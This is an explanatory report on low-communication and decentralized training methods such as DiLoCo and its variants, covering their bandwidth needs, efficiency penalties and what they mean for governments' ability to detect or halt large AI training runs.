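# Low-bandwidth and decentralized AI training and the data-center chokepoint

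## Why large-scale training has depended on a few facilities

Low-bandwidth training is a family of methods for training one AI model on chips that are far apart and exchange comparatively little data. Companies have mostly trained their largest models in one data center or a few neighbouring ones, where tens of thousands of specialized chips share a very fast local network and draw upwards of a hundred megawatts. If a computation can run only in a handful of huge buildings, a government can find it there and, if necessary, switch it off. Much of the thinking about how to regulate AI relies on this. How far it can continue to do so depends on why training has needed such buildings, and the reason is largely their fast networks.

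### What the chips do in a training step

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. They start out random. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model to predict every next token (a word or a piece of one) and compare the predictions with the actual text. Then they work backwards through the model to compute which small change to each parameter would have improved the predictions. The list of these changes is the gradient. It has one entry per parameter, so DeepSeek-V3's gradient is 671 billion numbers long. The chips apply the changes and run the next batch through the updated model.

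DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For most of the run, each step processed a batch of 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or about 63 million tokens in total. The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours. One chip would have needed about 300 years, even if the model had fit in its memory. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips at once and finished the stage in under two months.

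The simplest way to share out such work is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient from a different share of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients and all apply the result, so they begin the next step identical. They do this at every step because a gradient is a correction to one particular set of parameters. If the replicas skip the exchange, each drifts toward its own data, and their later gradients are corrections to different models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what these techniques mean for AI governance, notes that naive ways of exchanging less often degrade the result severely for this reason.

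DeepSeek also split the model itself. It used pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers of a model (the successive stages of its computation) on different machines that pass intermediate results along. It also spread the model's "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process any given token, over 64 chips in eight servers. Both methods send data between machines many times within a single training step. Even on DeepSeek's own network, the exchange between experts took about as long as the computing, so the engineers scheduled the two to run at the same time.

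### Bandwidth, latency and a run of 5,000 years

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is how long a signal takes to cross it. Distance adds little latency compared with the length of a training step, which takes seconds in a large run. A signal in glass fiber covers a kilometre in about five microseconds, so it completes a 4,800-kilometre loop in 24 milliseconds, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an October 2025 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. Bandwidth is the harder limit. By the same analysis, a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradient of a model with 560 million parameters in just under a second, but DeepSeek-V3 is more than a thousand times larger.

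In DeepSeek's cluster, links within a server carried 160 gigabytes per second, and links between servers carried 50. Each server held eight chips, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) specifies a network card of 400 gigabits per second for each chip. A typical household can upload about 60 megabits per second, so one of those cards can send between 6,000 and 7,000 times as much data per second as a home connection.

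What would happen if someone trained DeepSeek-V3 by plain data parallelism over such home connections? The calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) goes like this:

- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000.
- Data per update: 671 billion parameters × 32 bits × 2 (each replica sends its gradient and receives the average) ≈ 43 trillion bits.
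- Time per update: 43 trillion bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.
- Whole run: 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years.

DeepSeek's real run averaged about 20 seconds per update, including computing time. More participants would not shorten the 5,000 years, because each replica has to send a complete gradient regardless of how many others there are. Sending each number in 16 bits would only halve the figure. The example is a worst case that nobody proposes to try. It leaves out computing time and assumes that each household has a machine able to hold 2.7 terabytes of parameters, but it gives a fair idea of the gap. To finish in the run's real length over these links, traffic would have to shrink roughly 35,000-fold. Exchanging 500 times less often, as the DiLoCo method allows, would still leave about ten years. Training this way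 would therefore require much better links than a household's, a smaller model, or further cuts in traffic.

Slow exchange also wastes the chips. Kryś and colleagues imagine replicas that compute for 4 seconds and then spend 60 seconds synchronizing over the public internet, so the chips do useful work 6.25% of the time. Owners of expensive hardware therefore have a strong reason to put it where the network is fast, even if the slow run would finish eventually.

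### Pre-training and what comes after it

All of this describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then adjust the model in shorter stages, together called post-training, to make it follow instructions or reason through problems. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than 0.2%, though these figures exclude earlier research and experiments.

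Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the chips then update the parameters. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of forward passes (runs of text through the model) to backward passes (computations of a gradient) as high as about 1,000 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 in pre-training. A machine that only generates answers can send back text and scores, which are far smaller than a gradient. The larger the share of a training budget that goes to this stage, the less of the total work needs a fast network, though pre-training remains hard to do over slow links. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large future run to go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data.

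### The chokepoint argument

A chokepoint is a facility, link or supplier whose loss would stop a computation that has no substitute for it. The classic case for treating computing power this way comes from Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Big training clusters are easy to detect, they point out, because of their size and power draw, and whoever holds the chips can generally keep others from using them. Even a hacker who gets in loses access once the owner notices. Applied to cutting off a computation, the reasoning has four premises:

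1. Large-scale training needs links that exist only inside one facility or on dedicated fiber.
2. It therefore needs concentrated power.
3. Facilities with such links and such power are few, and someone can disconnect them.
4. Disconnecting them stops the computation.

For a while, American regulation assumed that large-scale training needed fast connections. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required owners to report any computing cluster that was in a single data center, had internal connections above 100 gigabits per second and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Many smaller sites joined by slow links would not have counted as a cluster under this definition. However, a separate clause covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP, the usual measure of a training run's size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

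Large training runs need fast links, but they don't strictly need all their power in one place, because dedicated fiber can connect distant sites. In October 2025, Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical run that would draw 10 gigawatts from 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The sites would use ordinary data parallelism, exchanging gradients at every step. With links of 6 petabits per second (30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable), they could synchronize a model of 72 trillion parameters in about 220 milliseconds, against nearly 5 seconds of computing per step. The fiber and switches would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Concentrating power is therefore convenient but not necessary, at least for a company that can lay its own cables. Epoch AI's *Power demands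 of frontier AI training* mentions that Google DeepMind had already trained models across several campuses. This weakens the chokepoint argument less than it might seem, because 23 sites of several hundred megawatts each, joined by a private fiber loop, would be hard to hide, and anyone who wanted to stop the run would have more sites and cables to target.

Low-communication methods go further because they weaken the premise about links for people who have no private fiber, but that is the only premise they address directly. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a way to train a model in separate blocks, makes the larger claim that a decentralized protocol directly counters the concentration of computing power. This seems too strong. Such a protocol can let small machines take part, but somebody still has to own enough of them and pay for the electricity.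 Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that low-communication training in general changes how developers can use computing power but does not reduce how much they need.

Low-bandwidth training affects the other premises indirectly. A run that tolerates slow links can draw its power from many places, though it needs at least as much in total. It can also use more facilities, including ones that were previously too small to matter, but the algorithm doesn't change how many chips are outside the big data centers or who holds them. If the run doesn't depend on any particular site, losing one may slow it rather than halt it, provided the software can handle the loss and no single machine has to merge all the updates. The fourth premise always depended partly on the availability of substitutes, since a disconnection interrupts even an ordinary run in one building rather than ending it if the owner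 has a saved copy of the model and can get equivalent chips elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on this concentration. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the assumption that the most advanced training happens in identifiable, centralized data centers "increasingly fragile", and thinks such training could become harder to detect within a decade if training across sites keeps scaling. *Beyond Training* (2026) claims that low-communication methods can make the computing and traffic at each location indistinguishable from non-AI work. That is believable for a rack of servers in an office building, but much less so for a site drawing 300 megawatts, which stays visible whatever its network traffic looks like. Sastry and colleagues had themselves conceded in a note that decentralized training might undermine detection if it became more viable,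 and Kryś and colleagues left open whether it could keep pace with the largest runs.

### One owner or many

It also matters who owns the sites. Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by the number of parties that contribute chips and the number of places where the chips stand, with an example for each combination they could find:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralized: xAI's Grok 3 | "Distributed": OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
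| Many parties | Hypothetical | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 |

Multi-site training means training one model on chips at sites far apart, whoever owns them. In decentralized training, which is one form of it, the chips come from many parties who answer to no single owner. For example, the startup Prime Intellect organized the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on several continents. People use the term "decentralized" loosely, and Epoch AI applies it to its 23-site plan even though one company could own all the sites.

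Large companies train across sites mainly because they cannot get enough power in one place, and they can afford the cables. Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft's deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers were worth over $10 billion. Decentralized projects instead want to pool hardware that no single participant could buy, often with the stated aim of breaking the big companies' hold on AI.

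A company with twenty sites has one management, so one order to stop a training run reaches every site. A network of volunteers may have nobody to receive the order, which Ansari and others call the "no off-switch" problem. Training without any central control is still mostly an ambition. As of mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized training protocol. Most protocols still relied on one server to merge the updates, or on an organization that assigned the work and kept track of the machines. Either can be a chokepoint even when the chips are spread around the world.

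Running a finished model is much easier to do at small sites than training one. Sastry and colleagues guessed that a single copy might need only a few dozen chips. Kryś and colleagues give the example of one Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which can run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Projects such as Petals split the work of answering a single request among strangers' machines. Cutting off the training sites therefore does nothing to copies of a model that other people already hold. However, serving a popular model to thousands of users at once still takes thousands of chips in specialized data centers.

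## How DiLoCo trains at separate sites, and what it costs

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) in November 2023. It is a form of data parallelism in which the replicas exchange their results once every few hundred steps instead of at every step. The replicas' parameters diverge between exchanges, and DiLoCo merges them with a second optimizer (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes).

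### One round, step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. Every site gets a copy of the current parameters, θ. With M sites there are M replicas.
2. Each replica trains on its own share of the data for H inner steps, without any contact with the others. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to scale each change.
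3. Each site subtracts its new parameters, θₘ, from the ones it started with. The average of these differences is the outer gradient: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
4. The outer optimizer, Nesterov momentum, adds Δ to a fading sum b of earlier outer gradients and then changes the parameters. In the notation of *SNOO* (2025), a paper on this kind of outer step, b becomes μb + Δ, and θ then becomes θ − η(μb + Δ). The number μ sets how slowly old outer gradients fade, and η is the outer learning rate.
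5. The new θ goes back to every site and the next round begins.

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 1.00, and two sites train it with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, the values Douillard and colleagues chose. After H inner steps, the parameter is 0.90 at the first site and 0.94 at the second.

- The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ = 0.08.
- The sum b was zero before this round, so now b = 0.08.
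- The change is 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.08) ≈ 0.106, and the new value is 0.894.

Plain averaging would have given 0.92. If the two sites lower the parameter by 0.07 and 0.05 in the next round, Δ is 0.06 and b grows to 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.132. The parameter then falls by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.132 + 0.06) ≈ 0.125, about twice as far as the sites moved it on average.

An outer step moves about as much data as one ordinary gradient exchange, but it happens H times less often. If an inner step takes a few hundred milliseconds, H = 500 means one exchange every few minutes. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated what this would do for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. To keep the chips computing half of the time, ordinary data parallelism would need 324 gigabits per second between sites. DiLoCo would need 4.3 at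 H = 100 and 1.7 at H = 300. That is still almost 30 times a household's upload speed, but a business connection could carry it. (Later variants compress the exchange and spread it out over time.)

DiLoCo does not reduce the bandwidth needed within a site. Each site must hold and train a complete replica of the model, so a very large model still requires many chips joined by fast links. With M sites, each needs 1/M of the chips used in the whole run.

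### Older methods, and the use of momentum

Charles and colleagues trace the idea of merging separately trained models to a 1993 paper by Mangasarian and Solodov, and several fields have reinvented it since. In local SGD, each machine takes several steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and then the machines average their parameters. SGD is the simplest optimizer and moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues presented in 2017, uses the same method on mobile phones so that people's data can stay there. Later work on federated learning treated the average parameter change as if it were a gradient and fed it to an outer optimizer.

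FedMom, the closest predecessor that Douillard and colleagues knew of, already used Nesterov momentum for the outer step, but with a one-layer network, two replicas and an exchange every 20 steps. DiLoCo used AdamW as the inner optimizer, raised H into the hundreds and trained transformers, the architecture of modern language models. The older methods are special cases of DiLoCo. The outer step is plain averaging when η = 1 and there is no momentum, and the whole procedure is ordinary data parallelism when H = 1 and the inner optimizer is SGD.

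Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers. Nesterov momentum worked best. Plain SGD and Adam both did poorly, and Adam was also unstable. They guessed that Nesterov's correction helps because each outer gradient spans hundreds of training steps.

Momentum favours directions that persist from round to round over those that depend on which text the replicas happened to see. If the average change Δ is the same in every round, the term in brackets eventually grows to ten times Δ, so with η = 0.7 the parameter moves seven times as far as it would under plain averaging. A change that flips sign every round stays at about its original size.

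This matters more with many replicas because averaging shortens the outer gradient. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) found that in most of the model, the changes from different replicas are almost at right angles to one another. If M such changes all have length R, their average is only about R/√M long, or 35% of R for eight replicas. With plain averaging, the merged model would therefore move much less than any single replica did. Consistent with this, Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate rises with the number of replicas and hardly depends on model size.

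But momentum also helps when there is only one replica and so nothing to average. Charles and colleagues ran DiLoCo this way, which saves no communication, and after tuning it reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at every model size they tested. So part of DiLoCo's performance comes from a better optimizer, which a company with one data center could use just as well.

Standard proofs don't apply to DiLoCo because the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) proves that, as the number of rounds grows, Nesterov acceleration in the outer step limits the harm from drift better than standard local SGD does. The proof assumes a simpler inner optimizer than AdamW, so it supports DiLoCo's use of Nesterov acceleration but doesn't fully explain it.

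### The 2023 experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then made eight replicas of it. Each replica trained for 64,000 more steps with an exchange every 500 steps, for a total of 128 outer steps. They grouped the text by similarity so that each replica saw a different kind. This should have made merging harder, but the final quality was about the same as with randomly shuffled text.

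The measure of quality is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. The time column below counts training steps and leaves out communication.

| Training method | Time | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
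| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than data parallelism with the same compute, while communicating 500 times less. This result made the method known, but it is a bit less impressive than it looks. The researchers tuned the outer optimizer but not the inner settings, so the large-batch baseline may not have been at its best. The last row shows that a single replica, trained for eight times as long with the same total compute, produced a better model than DiLoCo. DiLoCo therefore finishes sooner but uses compute less efficiently, which Douillard and colleagues list among its limitations.

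The DiLoCo paper also tested synchronization intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps. Lengthening the interval from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Increasing the number of replicas from eight to 64 used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

These results come from a very small model trained on an unusually large amount of text. The eight replicas together processed about 280 billion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, which gave them a lot of time to make up for a slow start.

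### The OpenDiLoCo replication

The first open replication came from Prime Intellect, the startup that later organized INTELLECT-1. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) again trained a 150-million-parameter model on C4 with eight replicas and H = 500, but started from random parameters. After 88,000 steps, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for data parallelism with the same compute and 16.17 for a single replica. The main result held, although this time DiLoCo matched data parallelism instead of beating it.

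However, the eight replicas only caught up with data parallelism at the very end. After 44,000 steps they were still well behind, and four replicas would have been more efficient. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that extra replicas improve the final model but don't speed up early training the way a larger batch does.

They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four replicas. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 with an exchange every 125 steps and 11.14 with one every 500. This run had half as many steps as the small experiment but a batch four times larger, so at H = 500 the replicas processed four times as much text between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a steeper effect in runs of 10 billion tokens, where DiLoCo's perplexity rose from 18.65 at H = 100 to 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000. DiLoCo has cut communication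 by a factor of 500 with almost no loss of quality in long runs of small models, but these results show that the same can't be assumed for every run.

Jaghouar and colleagues also tested the method on four machines in Canada, Finland and two American states. Each machine had eight H100 chips, and the connections between them ran at 127 to 935 megabits per second. The machines trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model for about 67 minutes at a time and then spent about 5 minutes averaging, so communication took 6.9% of the time. They did the averaging directly with one another, without a central server, although one company had rented all of them.

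### What each added replica costs

Charles and colleagues at Google have made the most careful measurements of how DiLoCo performs relative to data parallelism. They tested DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas, and compared the two methods at seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. For each combination, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. DiLoCo synchronized every 30 steps. They generally trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of compute.

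The total amount of text stayed the same however many replicas shared it, so the comparison shows what is lost by splitting a given computation among more sites. The 2023 comparison addressed a different question, because each replica added compute.

The table gives the difference in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from data parallelism. Plus signs mean that DiLoCo was worse.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
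|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

Charles and colleagues summarized the results in a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small runs to predict larger ones. The loss is approximately 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. Doubling the number of replicas raises the loss by about 0.8%, while doubling the number of parameters lowers it by about 6.6%.

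Loss falls so slowly with scale that even these small percentage differences take a lot of compute to make up. A model with twice the parameters is also trained on twice the text here, so its training takes four times the compute. By the fitted law, a loss that is 1% too high takes about 22% more compute to correct.

According to Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. Their results up to 2.4 billion parameters support this for every replica count above one, but their results for larger models are less clear. With four replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 0.26% higher than data parallelism's at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.29% higher at 10 billion, so the gap had stopped shrinking. The scaling laws they fitted separately to the two methods imply that four-replica DiLoCo should have been ahead at 10 billion. One possible reason it wasn't is that they predicted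 the settings for the 10-billion-parameter runs from smaller runs instead of searching for the best ones. The laws' predictions were also off by around 3% at that size, ten times the gap between the methods.

Results elsewhere vary with the data. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that DiLoCo sometimes slightly outperformed synchronous training in one small experiment on Wikipedia text. On a larger collection of web text, synchronous training did better at both 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

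### From 8 replicas to 10,000

These penalties would barely affect a company that splits a run among four or eight campuses. Regulators worry about runs on thousands of small sites, for which there are only extrapolations. Epoch AI infers from Charles and colleagues' data that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. It adds that, "naively" extrapolated, 10,000 replicas would need about 6 times the compute of a centralized run to reach the same performance.

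The second number follows from the first if the penalty is a fixed power of the number of replicas:

- Eight replicas: 8^p = 1.5, so p = log 1.5 ÷ log 8 ≈ 0.195.
- Ten thousand replicas: 10,000^0.195 ≈ 6.

Every eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute needed for the same result by 1.5. A network with as many chips as a big data center, spread over 10,000 sites, would do about a sixth as much useful work as the data center, even with perfect connections. That loss would be large but not prohibitive, since Epoch AI points out that longer training or more hardware can make up for it.

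The estimated compute penalty depends a lot on small choices, such as which model sizes to include. Under the law fitted to all model sizes, the compute needed grows as M^0.236, where M is the number of replicas. Eight replicas then need 1.6 times as much compute as one, and 10,000 need almost 9 times as much. The 2.4-billion-parameter models alone give a figure of 1.35 times for eight replicas.

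More seriously, the penalty may not follow a power law at all. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by the same percentage. In the 2.4-billion-parameter runs, the first doubling added about 0.3%, the second 0.4% and the third 0.8%. *LACCO* (2026), a paper on overlapping DiLoCo's communication with its computation, includes runs of a 134-million-parameter model with the total batch size held fixed. Going from two replicas to four raised DiLoCo's loss by 0.7%, from four to eight by 2.3%, and from eight to 16 by 3.8%. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas. The one that best predicted their held-out runs puts the number of replicas in the exponent, which makes the penalty grow much faster as replicas are added. That formula gives absurd results for 10,000 replicas, but it fits the measured range better than the power law does.

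*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) used 128 replicas, the most in any of these experiments. Its 178-million-parameter model, trained with H = 30, had a final loss 16.5% above data parallelism, while the power law predicts about 6%. In the runs of Charles and colleagues, a gap of 16.5% roughly separates a model of 180 million parameters from one of 40 million, which takes about a twentieth of the compute to train. Epoch AI's rule gives a compute penalty of only 2.6 times for 128 replicas. The comparison is rough because the data and settings differ, but the rule looks far too optimistic for small models.

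It may also be too pessimistic, for two reasons. The penalty for eight replicas fell from 3.9% to 1.1% as models grew, and anyone with 10,000 capable sites would presumably train a model much larger than 178 million parameters. Better merging also helps, and a modified outer step called IsoLoCo cut the loss gap at 128 replicas from 16.5% to 9.7%.

Charles and colleagues derived their law at an interval of H = 30, and found that loss rises with H, though less so for larger models. Quoting the 500-fold saving in communication together with the 1.5-fold penalty combines results from different experiments. In governance research, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) similarly uses a simulator that extrapolates penalties from experiments with at most 16 replicas to up to 250 times as many, as the paper acknowledges.

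So the factor of 6 is best treated as a placeholder. It is fairly safe to say that a handful of large sites can train together with little loss of efficiency, and that splitting the same chips among thousands of sites loses much more. Nobody has measured how much more for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### The critical batch size

A second limit on adding sites is how much text a training step can make use of. A gradient from a small batch is noisy because it depends on which sentences the batch happens to contain. A larger batch averages out the noise, so each step is better and training needs fewer of them. Past a certain point, called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate and doubling the batch again hardly reduces the number of steps needed, so extra chips mostly repeat work.

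In data parallelism, all replicas contribute to one batch, so the batch size limits how many chips can work at once. DiLoCo loosens this limit. Charles and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling the batch size hurt data-parallel training a lot but single-replica DiLoCo only a little. The best total batch size also grows with the number of replicas, M, in proportion to M^0.34. DiLoCo can therefore use more chips at once, and in their idealized calculations it finished sooner than data-parallel training in almost all settings, even over fast networks.

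But M^0.34 grows much more slowly than M. With eight replicas, the best total batch is twice as large as with one, so each replica gets a quarter of the batch that a single replica would. If the trend continued to 10,000 replicas, which is again an extrapolation, the total batch would be 23 times larger than with one, and each replica's share would be about 440 times smaller.

For example, dividing DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens among 23 sites gives each site 2.7 million tokens, but dividing it among 10,000 gives each only 6,300, or one and a half of the sequences that DeepSeek used. The inner steps would then be extremely noisy. If each of the 10,000 sites instead used a batch of 1 million tokens, together they would use 10 billion tokens per inner step, and the full 14.8 trillion training tokens would last for 1,480 inner steps. At H = 500, that is three outer steps, compared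 with 128 in the 2023 experiment.

Douillard and colleagues noted in their first paper that the outer step has, in effect, too large a batch, but that shrinking it would leave each replica with too small a batch to train stably. An operator can relax the limit by training a larger model on more text, since the best batch size grows with the model, but this takes more compute overall and more memory at each site. Both this limit and the replica penalty favour a few big sites over many small ones.

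### Whether the harm shows up in later training

Almost all of these results concern loss at the end of pre-training. A model with nearly normal loss could still have a weakness that appears only when developers turn it into an assistant. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) claim to have found such a weakness in a model trained with DiLoCo.

The researchers used nanochat, a compact program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that takes a model of about 550 million parameters through every stage of training for around $100. The stages are pre-training, "mid-training" on conversations and sample problems, and fine-tuning on example answers. One model was trained with ordinary data parallelism throughout. Another was trained with DiLoCo throughout, on eight replicas, with H = 100 in pre-training and H = 30 afterwards. A third, hybrid model used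 DiLoCo for pre-training and ordinary training for the later stages.

After pre-training, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a combined benchmark, against 0.207 for the ordinary model. The gap was far larger after fine-tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%, the ordinary model got 33.0%, the DiLoCo model 24.7% and the hybrid 24.5%. On a combined score for chat models, the ordinary model got 0.119 and the other two about 0.015. Acker and colleagues concluded that the replicas' internal representations drift apart during pre-training, and that later training cannot undo the damage to the merged model.

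The explanation for these striking numbers is doubtful. The DiLoCo model's loss was already 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the ordinary model's after pre-training. Acker and colleagues regard this gap as in line with earlier findings, but Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 for the same model size and number of replicas. Charles's team used a shorter synchronization interval and searched for the best settings, whereas the nanochat team took its settings from the literature, so its DiLoCo run may just have been poor. The study also doesn't compare the DiLoCo model with an ordinary model stopped early at the same loss, which would be needed to show that DiLoCo does damage beyond raising the loss. On several tests, the ordinary model did only slightly better than guessing, so a modest setback could wipe out its advantage.

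The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested the same question at a larger scale and reached the opposite conclusion. It pre-trained 5-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, using either ordinary data parallelism or Decoupled DiLoCo, a variant in which replicas don't have to wait for one another. It then post-trained all the models with the same light version of the recipe for Google's Gemma 4 models.

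| Test after post-training | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| GMMLU (many languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The scores don't show a collapse. The team responds that Acker and colleagues' DiLoCo model was already worse before post-training began, and that post-training doesn't close such gaps. The mixed scores don't prove the models are equal, though. The gain of almost 12 points in mathematics is unlikely to come from the training method, and if scores can vary that much by chance, they could also hide a moderate loss. The deficit of about 3 points in knowledge appeared again in a second DiLoCo run, in which the team simulated hardware failures.

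Google's model had nine times as many parameters as nanochat's. Its pre-training took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The whole nanochat pipeline takes less than four hours on eight H100 chips, which cannot perform much more than 10^20 FLOP in that time, so Google's run used at least 200 times as much compute. Google's replicas synchronized each part of the model every 24 steps, about four times as often as in nanochat's pre-training.

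Google's result should count for more than the nanochat study's on whether DiLoCo pre-training ruins a model for later stages, because Google's DiLoCo models were about as good as its ordinary ones before post-training began. However, Douillard and Charles, who helped develop DiLoCo, were among the leaders of the Google team. The result is also comparable only to nanochat's hybrid model, since all of Google's models went through the same post-training recipe. Neither study shows whether DiLoCo works for the later stages when the pre-trained model is sound.

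## Compressing the exchange and splitting the model between sites

A small or poorly connected site may still be unable to run DiLoCo, because every outer step sends one number per parameter over the link between sites, and every site needs enough memory to train a complete replica. Researchers have since cut the traffic by a further factor of up to about 100. The memory requirement has been harder to remove, and for large models it is now a bigger constraint than bandwidth on how small a site can be.

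### Total and peak traffic

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data that crosses a link but sends it in bursts. With an exchange every 100 steps (H = 100), the link is idle while the replicas train, and then the chips are idle while the link carries the whole outer gradient. The total determines how fast the link must be on average, but keeping the chips busy requires a faster link, and how much faster depends on the size of the bursts, or peak traffic.

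*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of three layers and synchronizing one fragment at a time. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the sites would exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still crosses the link once every 100 steps, so the total traffic stays the same, but in a 24-layer model each burst is an eighth as large as when the whole model is synchronized at once.

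The sites also keep training during the exchange. A site sends the outer gradient of a fragment, continues its inner steps, and receives the merged fragment a few steps later. By then its own copy has changed, so it takes a weighted average of the two. In a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Sites can use different delays, which lets faster and slower chips train together.

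The last change is quantization, or sending each number with fewer bits. Douillard and colleagues use four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so each value becomes a positive or negative power of two. The receiving site adds the values in 32 bits to keep the sum accurate. Unlike fragments and overlap, quantization reduces the total amount of data sent.

The table gives the link speed, in gigabits per second, that each version would need in simulation to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Every version of DiLoCo uses H = 100.

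| Method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| With fragments | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| With fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit values | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Larger models need slightly less bandwidth in the last three rows because their training steps take longer, which leaves more time for the transfer. The simulation assumes 0.1 seconds per step for the smallest model and 4.9 for the largest. A site with more chips would finish its steps sooner and need a faster link. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with steps of about 20 seconds, the full method could keep the chips busy almost all the time with 4 gigabits per second, while data parallelism would need about 1,000.

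Fragments and overlap only help an operator who wants to keep the chips busy. If the operator lets the chips sit idle half the time, the 10-billion-parameter model needs 1.7 gigabits per second with plain DiLoCo, and neither fragments nor overlap lowers that figure. Four-bit values lower it to 0.4 gigabits per second. An operator with time and spare chips therefore has to worry mainly about total traffic.

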